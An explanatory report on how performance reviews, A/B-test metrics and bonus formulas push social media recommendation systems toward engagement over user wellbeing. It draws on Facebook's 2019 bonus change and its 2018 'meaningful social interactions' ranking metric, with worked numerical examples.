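# How engineers' performance metrics push recommendation systems toward engagement over user wellbeing

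## How feeds are ranked and how the people who build them are judged

Social media companies use software called recommendation systems to choose and order the posts or videos in each user's feed. Early feeds mostly showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. Large platforms now rank posts mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement means the behaviour platforms can record, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares, visits and time spent.

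User wellbeing concerns how well people's lives go, including whether they endorse their own use of the product. Companies can measure it only imperfectly, through surveys and experiments, and it can diverge from engagement. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people on Facebook engaged more with posts the closer those posts came to breaking the platform's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a group of academic and industry experts, quotes the passage but rejects his description of the pattern as natural, because people learn from the ranking what to post.

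Engineers and product managers build these systems, and their employers judge them largely by "impact", meaning measured results that a manager can credit to their work. On a feed, engagement is the easiest result to measure. Critics conclude that the way companies judge staff pushes feeds toward content and designs that leave users worse off. That conclusion combines three claims: that companies reward staff for engagement, that ranking by engagement amplifies outrage (shows it more often or higher up than a plainer feed would), and that the rewards cause the amplification. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, a company could reward its engineers for engagement but have a feed that amplifies outrage because of pressure from advertisers, or its feed could hold people's attention for hours without making them angry.

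### From predictions to an ordered list

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that the goals a company may have, such as revenue, contented users or a better public debate, don't determine which of several hundred posts its software should show a person first. Nobody can trace the long-term effect of one placement, but clicks and likes arrive within seconds for every post, so companies use engagement as a proxy for the larger goals.

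LinkedIn's feed shows the usual sequence, which Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*. The system first gathers candidate posts from several sources. A model then predicts, for each post, the chance that this particular member will linger on it, like it, comment on it or share it. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the products to get a ranking score, sorts the posts by score and applies a few final business rules. In symbols, with *p* for each predicted chance and *w* for its weight:

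score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

A feed's ranking depends heavily on the weight given to each action. In an invented example with two posts, a like has a weight of 1, a share has a weight of 3, and a comment is tried at two different weights.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score if a comment weighs 2 | Score if a comment weighs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
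| A friend's holiday photograph | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| A quarrel about a local road scheme | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.76 |

The photograph ranks first until the comment weight passes 4.25, when the quarrel overtakes it. The predictions and the users' habits stay the same, and the order changes only because someone has edited the weight.

Instagram's feed uses a weighted sum of the same kind. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta staff, reports that adding a term to the sum is a configuration change that goes live within hours and can be reversed as quickly. Meta tunes the weights with Bayesian optimisation rather than having engineers pick them all by hand. This procedure tries settings on live traffic and uses the results to choose the next settings, with the aim of improving a few top-level metrics.

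Outsiders rarely see the real weights in a ranking system, but X, formerly Twitter, published its weights and ranking code in August 2026, as TechCrunch reported in a story excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one outsider's reading of that code, counts about sixty predictions per post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and copying the link 20. Some weights are negative, including −234 for reporting a post. Each weight multiplies a prediction about one viewer and takes no account of how many people have already liked or reported the post, so people who say that one report cancels 468 likes are misreading the weights. If the model gives a viewer a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting a post, the report term takes 0.0234 off the score, about what a 4.7% chance of a like adds.

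The weights also change. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who follows the code releases, puts the like weight at 0.708 by early December and reports that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" grew from −43.2 in August to −55.72. One user's thread is weak evidence for any single figure, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, about an earlier release of the code, describes frequent weight changes as normal for platforms.

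### What it takes to launch a change

An engineer who wants to change the comment weight, or anything else in the feed, normally has to win an A/B test first. The company randomly splits users into two groups, gives one the new version, leaves the other on the old one, and compares the groups. Because the split is random, any difference too large to be explained by chance was caused by the change.

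The comparison is based on core metrics, the few numbers a company uses to judge its product. LinkedIn's are time spent and the volume of likes, comments and reshares. Hertel and colleagues report that their new ranking model raised these by 2.10% and 3.52% respectively. *Heterogeneous Ranking in Industrial-Scale Recommender Systems* (2026) measures daily users and posts viewed in seven-day tests on 1% of the traffic of Discover, a feed with hundreds of millions of daily users. *RankMixer* (2025), on another very large feed, uses days active, time in the app, videos finished, likes and comments. These metrics are very close to what the ranking score already predicts, so a team that improves the predictions will usually raise its core metrics too.

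Chen and colleagues gave each version in their Instagram experiments 3% of traffic and compared results over seven days. For most changes the main metric was sessions, the number of separate visits, because a person has to decide to come back and reordering posts cannot easily inflate the number. One bundle of changes was approved for a rise of 0.030%, a gain that is worthwhile at Instagram's scale.

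A change that raises a core metric may still be rejected, because companies also set guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen by more than a fixed margin. *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, by Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, describes Spotify's rule for combining both kinds of metric, under which a change should launch only if at least one success metric improves significantly, every guardrail metric stays demonstrably within its margin, no metric shows evidence of decline and the test ran properly.

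Suppose a social media company adopts this rule and guards the share of users who tell a survey that their feed was worth their time, with a margin of 1%. A change lifts time spent by 0.5%. The survey share falls by 0.3%, and the uncertainty around that estimate runs from a fall of 0.7% to a rise of 0.1%. The whole range lies inside the margin and includes zero, so the change launches. If the true loss really is 0.3%, and nine similar changes follow, the survey measure ends up about 3% lower without any single test having raised an alarm. (Holdouts, random groups of users whom a company keeps on the old version for months, exist partly to catch losses that pile up in this way.)

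Each added guardrail metric makes a harmless change less likely to pass. If each one has an 80% chance of clearing such a change, and they vary independently, ten of them together will clear it only about 11% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues address this by designing tests with more statistical power for each metric, which in practice means more users or more time. A team in a hurry therefore has a reason to use fewer guardrails, and users are protected only against the losses that those guardrails measure.

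Companies sometimes launch changes that reduce engagement. Instagram added a ranking term based on the chance that a viewer would tap "See more" to ask for similar posts. The term led to a 0.63% increase in a measure of interest in posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, and Meta launched it even though it lowered time spent in the feed by 0.118%.

Gains measured at launch can also fade. Meta approved another Instagram term because of a 0.066% gain in sessions, which it had replicated. Eight weeks later, after continual retuning of the weights around the term, Chen and colleagues found no gain in sessions, though the term still raised time spent. Whether an engineer's performance review uses the launch result or the later one matters a good deal for their career.

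### The review cycle

A team first sets goals for moving certain numbers over a quarter or half-year, often called OKRs ("objectives and key results"), and its members choose projects to meet them. Once or twice a year, each employee writes a self-assessment listing the results they claim, colleagues add feedback, and the manager drafts an evaluation. Managers then compare their drafts in closed meetings, called calibration, and settle on ratings that help determine bonuses, stock awards, promotions and sometimes dismissals.

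Companies review engineers' performance in different ways, and their methods have changed over time. In the essay *Hell is other people*, lcamtuf, an engineer with long experience of large technology firms, recalls that managers alone used to decide. Google moved toward peer review, hoping to make the process fairer, and other firms copied it. By this account, the reform only partly worked. Colleagues write bland praise, so managers still make the real decisions, now in long meetings where they fit people to a curve. At many firms, a committee of senior staff who do not know the candidate makes the final decision on promotion. Some firms hold reviews yearly instead of half-yearly, and ranking employees against one another may be official policy or an informal practice.

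Kent Beck, a programmer who received such ratings at Facebook, says that engineers can take risks early in the review period. Toward the end, if nothing has worked, they need anything that will count as evidence within three months, then two, then one. Important work that won't show up in a review loses out, and Beck came to hate the question "Is that OKR work?" He advises engineers to take measurements before and after each project so that their manager has an easy story to tell.

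Beck sees performance reviews as a way to align employees with investors, while lcamtuf sees them as a response to employees' own demand for fairness. On either view, employees need a result that will convince a room of people who know little about their work, and hardly anything does that better than a percentage from an A/B test.

LinkedIn's *Metrics and Performance Reviews*, a guide to judging software engineers, recommends that managers measure the effect of an engineer's work. It warns against rating engineers by output, such as lines of code or bugs fixed, because a rational person will then split one change into a hundred. Its example for a product that users see is a project to improve engagement, where the effect measured in an experiment becomes the metric for the engineer's work, provided the effect still shows after release. That condition is sensible, but the objection to counting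 lines of code also applies to engagement figures. An engineer rated on engagement has the same reason to find easy ways of raising it, and those may harm users.

*Better Feeds* states that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. The group behind it includes people who have worked on these systems, which gives the claim some credibility, but the paper offers no pay records to support it. It also recommends legally requiring platforms to publish the metrics they use to judge product teams, which suggests that outsiders can check little of this now. The strength of the incentive varies. Beck advises engineers to work out what is really at stake, and is unconcerned by a rating system in which almost nobody loses a job and the best grade brings a 5% pay rise, compared with 2% for a poor one.

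### Paying for one task out of two

The worry about such systems is older than social media. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, which catalogues organisations that hope for one behaviour but reward another. Universities, for instance, hope for good teaching but reward publications. Kerr thought one cause was a fascination with objective criteria, which leads people to reward what they can count.

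In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop on recommendation systems, gives an example from news. Early systems treated a click on a headline as a sign that the reader valued the article, and clickbait emerged because headlines could attract clicks to articles that readers didn't value.

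Kerr and Goodhart describe a hazard without saying how large it is or when an employer should accept it. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom supplied the theory in 1991 with their multitask model. In the model, an employee divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure the results of one well and the other badly. Because effort is limited, working harder on one task leaves less effort for the other or makes that effort more tiring.

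A simplified version with numbers shows the mechanism. An engineer works 40 hours a week. She spends *x* hours on raising engagement and *y* on protecting wellbeing. She finds both satisfying, but each further hour on the same task is less so. The next hour is worth 40 − *x* to her on engagement and 40 − *y* on wellbeing. With no other incentive, she splits the week evenly. Now the company adds a reward worth *b* for each hour's worth of engagement results, and nothing for wellbeing, which it cannot measure well. She shifts hours to engagement until another hour is worth the same to her on either task, which happens when 40 − *x* + *b* = 40 − *y*. Since *x* + *y* = 40, she ends up spending 20 + *b*/2 hours on engagement and 20 − *b*/2 on wellbeing. Suppose also that the product needs both kinds of work, so that its long-run value to the company is *x* times *y*.

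| Reward *b* | Hours on engagement | Hours on wellbeing | Long-run value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| 10 | 25 | 15 | 375 |
| 20 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

From the top row to the bottom, the measured result doubles and the value of the product falls to zero. The engineer cares about users as much as before, but spending an hour on them now means giving up more of her bonus. In the full model, a bonus can also increase total effort, which is why employers offer one, so the employer has to weigh the extra work against the work diverted away from users.

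A company could also pay engineers for improving wellbeing, but a strong reward is expensive when the measure is poor. If a survey captures only a quarter of what an hour of wellbeing work achieves, the company would have to pay 80 per survey point to balance an engagement reward of 20. Random changes in the survey score would then move an engineer's pay four times as much as they would at a rate of 20. People dislike pay that depends on luck, so the company would have to pay engineers more to accept it.

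Holmström and Milgrom drew several remedies from this. One is to weaken the incentive on the task that is easy to measure. When the neglected task matters enough, a flat salary can beat any bonus, even if the employer can measure the other task perfectly. Better measures also help by making it cheaper to reward the neglected task. An employer can also separate the jobs, giving the measurable work to people with strong incentives and the rest to people it pays and judges differently. Integrity teams, which work to reduce harmful content and behaviour on a platform, seem to be an example. On a feed, however, the separation is incomplete because both groups adjust the same ranking score, and a launch by one can undo the other's work.

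It is debatable how well the model fits feed engineers. They are not paid a piece rate, and a good manager can reward work that no dashboard records, as LinkedIn's guide urges. A company that judges its feed by return visits may also unintentionally measure some of the harm to users, if people who feel worse for using a product come back less. If they keep coming back, the metrics will not show the harm, because someone who regrets an hour in an app and opens it again the next morning counts as a success on every core metric described above.

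### What advertising and competition would do anyway

A company that depends on advertising would want engaged users however it rated its engineers. According to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these "represent the user attention they can sell to advertisers". *Better Feeds* adds that investors reward companies that deliver large audiences. Competition also pushes platforms toward engagement, since time that users stop spending on one platform may go to a rival. Narayanan described Instagram and Facebook shifting toward recommended posts under pressure from TikTok's success.

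Meta's own account of Instagram complicates the case for blaming performance reviews. People choose the metrics and propose the terms to be tuned, but an automated procedure tunes the weights and drives the feed toward those metrics. That procedure gets no performance rating, so much of the daily push toward them doesn't depend on engineers' ambition.

Advertising is also only a partial explanation. Partnership on AI found that engagement dominated recommendation systems in practice even at the BBC, a public-interest broadcaster. It argued that engagement tracks business goals whether the money comes from advertisements, subscriptions or philanthropy, because a system that nobody engages with has no users. That leaves ease of measurement as a separate cause, which influences companies as well as their staff.

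In the multitask model, engineers pursue the measured task further than the company itself would want, which hurts the company. If reviews have this effect independently of business pressures, companies should sometimes discover that launches that raised a team's numbers later lost the business users or money. New review criteria should also change what engineers build, even if the advertising business stays the same. If revenue and competition are instead the main cause of the push toward engagement, engineers are delivering what their executives want, the harm to users never appears in the company's accounts, and new review criteria will change little unless the company's own goals also change.

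## Facebook's performance reviews and the 2019 change to its bonuses

In February 2019, Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) changed part of the formula that set its employees' bonuses, dropping user growth and adding progress on social problems. If bonus criteria drive what engineers build, this change should have altered the products. The evidence is uneven, because company filings give exact figures for only a few executives, and most of what outsiders know about ordinary staff comes from former employees, many of them unnamed.

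### Ratings and the pay formula

Facebook's goals and bonuses ran on a half-year cycle. Two of its personnel chiefs, Lori Goler and Janelle Gale, described the reviews in a 2016 Harvard Business Review article with the psychologist Adam Grant, which BusinessDay reprinted. As at other firms, the process included peer feedback and a managers' meeting, but colleagues usually showed their feedback to the person under review, and managers wrote the reviews only after they had met. Analysts checked the reviews for bias without seeing the managers' names. A fixed formula turned each rating into pay, and managers had no say in the amount.

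Facebook rated employees from "doesn't meet expectations" to "redefines expectations", and they could not appeal, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Still Prioritizing Scale Over Safety*, a December 2019 report based on interviews with current and former staff. Product managers' ratings depended heavily on "impact", which in practice meant hitting a metric. Impact could make up a large part of an employee's evaluation, depending on job and seniority. Data scientists used years of records to estimate how much a team could grow its product, and the team based its six-month goals on that estimate. The goal was usually growth, though some teams had others, such as reducing harmful behaviour.

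Facebook's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2020), the document it sent shareholders before their annual meeting, gives the bonus formula for executives:

bonus = salary earned × target percentage × individual percentage × company percentage

The individual percentage came from the person's performance review. In 2019 it could be 0%, 85%, 100%, 125%, 200% or 300%, and someone who met expectations got 100%. A board committee chose the company percentage, which was the same for every executive. Entrepreneur reported that ordinary employees' bonuses depended on the same four factors.

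Former employees also described stack ranking, in which managers must spread their staff across the ratings in set proportions, so some people have to be rated near the bottom. CNBC reported in January 2019 that former staff blamed it for a "cult-like" atmosphere. Others told Business Insider (2019) that the rating "meets most" was really a failing grade. They said it put people on an improvement plan that ended in dismissal, and one had never met anyone who stayed after receiving it twice in a row. A Facebook spokesperson disputed that the company used stack ranking and denied that two "meets most" ratings led to an improvement plan.

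That dispute may be partly about words. In a 2020 review on Taro, a careers site for software engineers, an anonymous employee wrote that stack ranking was built into Facebook's software and its training for managers. The employee was furious with the company, and one such review proves little. According to unnamed sources in a news story excerpted by Slashdot, managers rated about 10% of Meta's staff as underperforming in early 2023, a share the sources considered normal for the years before the pandemic. Even without a written quota, managers can reach much the same proportions every time because their superiors expect it.

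A curve, official or not, discourages people from helping colleagues. The Taro reviewer recalls that a close colleague avoided talking to them because either one's success would count against the other. An engineer in that position who spends a week fixing a problem in another team's product loses a week of measurable work and improves a rival's results.

Facebook consulted more than 300 employees about its performance ratings through focus groups and a survey, and 87% wanted to keep them. Goler, Gale and Grant argued that companies that abolish ratings still rate people, but not openly. They also argued that a fixed formula is fair because it keeps bonuses from depending on "someone's opinion". One former product manager who complained to BuzzFeed News that Facebook tied metrics too tightly to performance was still "pro-metrics".

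A bonus formula prevents less favouritism than this suggests, because managers still decide ratings by discussion, so they argue about the rating instead of the bonus. In that discussion, a measured result gives an engineer some protection if their manager is indifferent.

### One feature, one half-year

A former product manager told BuzzFeed News that the team in charge of Pages, the profiles that businesses keep on Facebook, had "monthly active businesses" as its metric. This counted businesses whose administrators had used Facebook's tools within the month. To raise the number, the team kept sending administrators notifications about anything at all so that they would sign back in and count as active, even though it knew the messages would annoy people.

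The dates and figures in this example are invented, because the product manager gave none. In January the team takes on a goal of raising the number of active businesses from 600,000 to 630,000. In February it tests new notifications on a random sample of administrators for two weeks. More of those administrators sign in, no other metric on the team's dashboard gets worse, and the team launches the feature in March. By the end of June there are 632,000 active businesses. The engineers cite the gain in their self-assessments, their manager can easily make their case to the other managers, and the formula converts their ratings into bonuses.

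Meanwhile, administrators tire of the messages, and by September 50,000 of them have turned off all notifications, including those for customer questions. Customers wait longer for answers, and some give up. The resulting drop appears in the metrics of a messaging team that had nothing to do with the launch.

The Pages team's ratings were settled before any of this happened. Even if the damage had come earlier, it probably wouldn't have shown up in the review, because it affected another team's metric, and the messaging team would have struggled to trace its loss to one launch among hundreds. A long-running holdout could have revealed the connection, but only if someone had thought to check customers' messages in an experiment about notifications. The Pages team's new half-year goal starts from 632,000. As administrators stop responding to the old notifications, the easiest way to meet that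 goal is to send more.

Facebook told BuzzFeed News that its evaluations reward "both short and long-term work" and that how product managers get results matters as much as the results. It also said its investment in virtual reality proves it looks well beyond six months. That investment shows that executives will fund a distant goal, but it doesn't address the complaint about Pages, that a team could earn good ratings from a feature it expected users to dislike.

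Some changes that users welcome also look like failures on a growth metric. The same former product manager remembered a senior official telling staff it was extremely worrying that people were opening the app 12 times a day, down from the usual 14. The product manager guessed that everyone who had cut down was glad to have done so, but a team judged on visits had no need to check.

### Getting credit for something that did not happen

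Reviews based on impact are harder for integrity staff than for product teams, whose success shows up as a rising metric. An integrity team may succeed by preventing a riot or a fraud, which leaves it with no event to report.

When a harm is rare, a manager can learn little from one half-year about whether a team has made it less likely. Suppose a kind of disaster has a 10% chance of happening in any half-year, and a team's work cuts that to 5%. Halving the risk is a great achievement, but it raises the chance of a half-year without a disaster only from 90% to 95%. A manager who began by thinking the work equally likely to be effective or useless should, after six months without a disaster, put the chance that it was effective at 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If the disaster does happen, the team appears to have failed, although it may have halved the risk. Any engagement lost because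 of the team's work, however, shows up in an A/B test within a week or two.

Common harms are easier to measure. A company can compare how often two randomly assigned groups of users report bullying, much as it compares their clicks, and an integrity engineer can cite the difference in a performance review.

Karen Hao gives the fullest account of this work at Facebook in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (2021), for which she interviewed executives and current and former employees. Krishna Gade, who managed news feed engineering from 2016 to 2018, told her that teams tested new models for their effect on likes, comments and shares. If a model reduced engagement too much, the team discarded it. This applied to models for catching posts that broke the rules as well as to ranking models, so integrity engineers' work was tested on the measure it was most likely to lower.

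A former AI researcher who joined Facebook in 2018 told Hao their team had found that people who engaged with melancholy posts, a possible sign of depression, could end up seeing more and more negative material. The team proposed that the feed stop maximising engagement alone for these users. The project met resistance, as leaders hesitated over anything that lowered engagement. Because reviews and salaries depended on completing projects, staff learned to drop those that ran into objections. A Facebook spokesperson could find no documentation of the proposal.

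Leaders were much keener on a model that used viewers' comments to predict when somebody broadcasting live was at risk of suicide, so that reviewers could alert the emergency services. The model required no change to the ranking and hardly affected engagement. The researcher thought the task nearly impossible and called the project a "PR stunt". Facebook disagreed, saying that the team had since identified people at risk and increased the number of wellness checks. It has not released figures on how many of those checks involved real emergencies. An engineer can put the number of checks in a self-assessment, even though it does not show how many people the work helped.

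Hao's reporting is consistent with the idea that reviews discouraged integrity work, but also with other explanations. In several of her cases, a senior executive or the policy department stopped the project, so it would have ended under any rating system. One former researcher said that policy staff blocked a detector for medical misinformation because it affected conservative users more than liberal ones, a political motive that has little to do with performance metrics. A spokesperson for the policy team called reported cases of this kind isolated and mischaracterised. Hao traces the company's choices to Zuckerberg's desire for growth. If she is right, the reviews mostly passed his priorities down to employees.

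### The new criteria of February 2019

Zuckerberg announced the bonus change to staff on 5 February 2019. *Facebook's Employee Bonuses Now Hinge on 'Social' Progress* (Lev-Ram, 2019) reported that it covered nearly 36,000 employees. The old formula had used six factors, including user growth, more sharing by users and better product quality. The Irish Times also listed revenue and savings from efficiency. Quartz's *Facebook will start measuring "social" good in its employee performance reviews* reported that user growth and revenue were also among the criteria for executives' bonuses in 2017.

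According to Lev-Ram, the new list had four goals: to make progress on the big social problems facing Facebook and the internet as a whole, to create products that leave people better off, to help the businesses that depend on Facebook, and to explain the company and its role in the world more clearly. None had a fixed weight, and the board's compensation committee would judge overall performance against them.

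Mike Schroepfer, then the chief technology officer, told Lev-Ram there was no easy formula for measuring progress on the new goals. "This is going to be our first time figuring this out," he said. He pointed to figures Facebook already tracked, such as the number of fake accounts it took down each day. That number is a poor measure of success because it rises both when the company gets better at catching fake accounts and when people create more of them. It would fall if a team made fake accounts not worth creating.

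According to Entrepreneur, the change altered only the criteria for the company percentage in the bonus formula. An engineer's own rating still came from the half-year review, in which managers compared the engineer's achievements with the team's goals.

### What an engineer stood to gain or lose

Payscale's *Can You Nudge Your Employees to Advance Social Progress?* repeats journalist Casey Newton's estimate that an employee with a $150,000 salary might receive a $22,500 bonus if both they and the company met expectations. That is 15% of salary, or 13% of salary and bonus combined. The table applies the formula to this employee over a full year, using the individual percentages Facebook published for executives. The percentages for ordinary employees may have differed.

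| Outcome | Bonus | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Individual and company percentages both 100% | $22,500 | – |
| Company percentage rises to 110% | $24,750 | +$2,250 |
| Company percentage falls to 75% | $16,875 | −$5,625 |
| Individual percentage falls to 85% | $19,125 | −$3,375 |
| Individual percentage rises to 125% | $28,125 | +$5,625 |
| Individual percentage rises to 200% | $45,000 | +$22,500 |

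The 75% row shows what would happen if the committee weighted the four goals equally and decided that Facebook had failed completely on social issues. The employee would lose $5,625, about 3% of cash pay, which is the same amount they would gain by moving up one step in their own review, from 100% to 125%. The committee had full discretion and could have chosen a lower company percentage, but it set the percentage for executives at 110% for both halves of 2019.

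An engineer also has far more control over their own rating than over the company's record. Suppose all $5,625 depended on social progress and each of the 36,000 employees had an equal influence on it. An engineer who gave up a launch that would harm users would protect about 16 cents of their own bonus, but might lose the whole step in their rating. Senior people have more influence, but they also have larger individual bonuses to lose.

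The new criteria could still have worked through managers, who may set their teams different goals when a chief executive tells the whole company what its bonuses depend on. Those goals then count in individual reviews. Every insider who spoke to BuzzFeed News at the end of 2019 thought the change was a step in the right direction, as was Facebook's earlier switch to "meaningful social interactions" as a feed target. Some of them worried that the company was only swapping one metric for another. BuzzFeed News also found that, ten months after the announcement, Facebook still judged product managers mostly on growth. In March 2021 Hao wrote that pay incentives were "still tied to engagement and growth metrics". She cites no source for this, but it agrees with what the product managers had said.

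Facebook introduced the new criteria for everyone at once, so there was no control group like the one it expects for a change to its feed. It was also changing much else at the time, and its safety and security workforce had tripled to more than 30,000 in about two years. Nobody can separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of the extra staff. The case is also a weak test of incentives because the company barely changed the incentive for an individual engineer.

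### What became of the scheme

Facebook kept the four goals for several years. In the second half of 2019, it added the words "including privacy, safety, and security" to the goal about social issues. Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2022) lists the same four goals for 2021 and 2022, still without weights. The company percentage was 110% for the first half of 2021 and 100% for the second.

In the autumn of that second half, Frances Haugen, a former product manager, made public a large collection of internal documents about harm to users. Facebook replied that a "curated selection" from millions of documents could not support fair conclusions about the company, and that it did not profit at the expense of people's safety or wellbeing (Fortune, 2021). Meta did not link the lower percentage to her disclosures. The factors it said the committee had considered included regulatory obligations,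 spending on safety, short videos, business results and the company's new name. If ordinary staff had the same percentage, an employee earning $150,000 a year received about $1,125 less for the half-year.

Executives' bonuses depended on a similar mixture. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, received a bonus of $902,740 for 2019. The reasons given for the first half of the year were her response to concerns about the platform, strong business results and revenue growth, and recruitment. She also received shares worth $20 million that year, so even a bonus that depended entirely on social progress would have been a small part of her pay.

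Ordinary staff also have a stake in Meta's share price. Meta (2024) reported that its stock plan had about 170 million shares promised, nearly all to employees, but not yet handed over. They were worth about $83 billion at the price on 1 April 2024. Stock awards give staff a reason to care about advertising revenue, and therefore about engagement, whatever the bonus criteria are. The awards also generally pay out over four years, which gives staff a reason to avoid harms that a half-year review misses. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta in two cases about harm to children, and its share price fell 8%.

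Meta has recently increased executives' bonuses without making the criteria more specific. Fortune (2025) reported that the target bonus for top executives other than Zuckerberg rose from 75% of salary to 200%, starting in 2025. Meta (2026) told shareholders that the 2025 bonuses had no set financial metrics or weights, and that the committee had considered revenue in particular when choosing the company percentage. Revenue is also the only measure the company lists as linking executives' pay to its performance.

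Meta does not describe its current review rules for ordinary employees in its filings, but people can still lose their jobs over poor ratings. The company increased executives' bonuses shortly after laying off about 3,600 people it described as low performers. An engineer at Meta has more reason to worry about the next half-year's rating than an engineer at a firm that rarely dismisses anyone.

In 2026 a group of shareholders asked Meta's board to study whether it could tie executives' pay to child safety. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026), which argues for the proposal, criticises the pay programme for having no measurable, weighted condition on child safety. Meta's own description of the bonuses is consistent with this criticism. The board opposed the proposal, replying that the existing programme already supports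 the company's priorities, that its committee is best placed to design executives' pay, and that the study was unnecessary. The proposal went to the annual meeting on 27 May.

Proxy Impact notes that companies in energy, mining and pharmaceuticals already link bonuses to safety. This is easier for a mining company, because it can count the injuries at its own sites and usually knows what caused them. Meta would first have to choose a measure of harm to children that its executives could not improve by discouraging reports or searching less thoroughly for harm. Currently, the committee can reward progress on safety whenever it thinks there has been some, but shareholders cannot tell how much of a bonus was for safety and how much was for revenue.

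## Facebook's 2018 switch to meaningful social interactions

Facebook changed the main measure of its feed's success in January 2018, about a year before it rewrote its bonus criteria in February 2019. The new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), was a weighted count of likes, reactions, comments and shares. Zuckerberg presented the change as good for users' wellbeing. Some of Facebook's own researchers soon concluded that it rewarded angry posts, and in April 2020 Zuckerberg required that one of their remedies not reduce MSI by much.

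Outsiders know this from the internal documents that Frances Haugen copied before she left Facebook in May 2021 and gave to US regulators, Congress and the press. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues count more than 1,300 documents in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, including research reports, proposals, presentations and conversations between employees. The documents are good evidence of what staff measured and worried about, but weaker evidence of why executives made their decisions.

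### Why Facebook changed the target

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook all fell during 2017. Hagey and Horwitz reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Wall Street Journal, 2021) that people had also been writing fewer original posts for years, and that nothing the company tried had reversed this. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. The teams who studied the problem concluded that video and other professional content was probably part of the cause, but one data scientist later admitted that they "never really figured out why metrics declined".

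In public, Zuckerberg gave a different reason. He said research had shown that passively watching videos was worse for people's wellbeing than interacting with others, so the feed would now favour friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The two reasons are compatible, and an employee gave both in an internal training video, citing an "ethical duty" to users and saying that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But Facebook judged the new feed by counting interactions, which it was short of, whereas a company concerned only with wellbeing could have asked people how they felt after using it.

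Facebook set the weights in little more than a month. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the same documents, describes the process. Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many put a low value on having their posts reshared. Staff also used experiments that had given some people's posts a few extra likes or comments. They used the results to predict how many more posts a person would write after receiving each kind of feedback. The weights therefore partly reflected how well an interaction kept people posting, which is useful to Facebook whether or not anyone finds the interaction meaningful.

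### Scoring two posts

Metz gives these weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz list some event replies at 5 points and others at 30. A comment was significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

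The two posts below are invented. Friends respond to the first, and their interactions count in full. Strangers argue under the second, so its total is multiplied by 0.3.

| Interaction | A friend's wedding photograph | A stranger's post about a school closure |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 60 (60 points) | 20 (20 points) |
| Love reactions | 20 (100) | 0 |
| Angry reactions | 0 | 30 (150) |
| Reshares without text | 0 | 10 (50) |
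| Significant reshares | 0 | 10 (300) |
| Significant comments | 5 (150) | 40 (1,200) |
| Total | 310 | 1,720 |
| After the multiplier | 310 | 516 |

The argument still scores higher, even though Facebook deducts 70% of its points because it is between strangers. Most of its score comes from comments, and Facebook gives a five-word insult as many points as a five-word congratulation.

MSI itself counted interactions that had already happened, so to increase it the feed ranked posts by the interactions it predicted.

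The change worked by Facebook's usual measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018 it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. A research note from November 2019, which Metz quotes, calls MSI "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, including revenue. But it reduced daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September 2018 Facebook had picked 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more video. In early 2019 the ranking team decided that pursuing MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits.

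### Points from further down the chain

Besides predictions of what the person viewing the feed would do, the ranking included a term that staff called "downstream MSI". It raised a post's score if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it later, as it passed along a chain of reshares.

Suppose the system is choosing between two posts for a user called Ana. In a simplified version of the calculation, each post's score is:

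score = points expected from Ana + (chance that Ana reshares × points expected from people further down the chain)

Ana has a 10% chance of writing a significant comment on her cousin's news, which adds 3 points to the post's score. She won't reshare it, so its total is 3. She has only a 4% chance of writing a significant comment on a rumour about a politician, which adds 1.2 points. But she has a 3% chance of resharing the rumour, and the system predicts that her reshare would lead to 100 points of comments and further shares by other people. That adds 3 points, for a total of 4.2. The rumour ranks higher because of those predicted responses, even though Ana is less than half as likely to comment on it.

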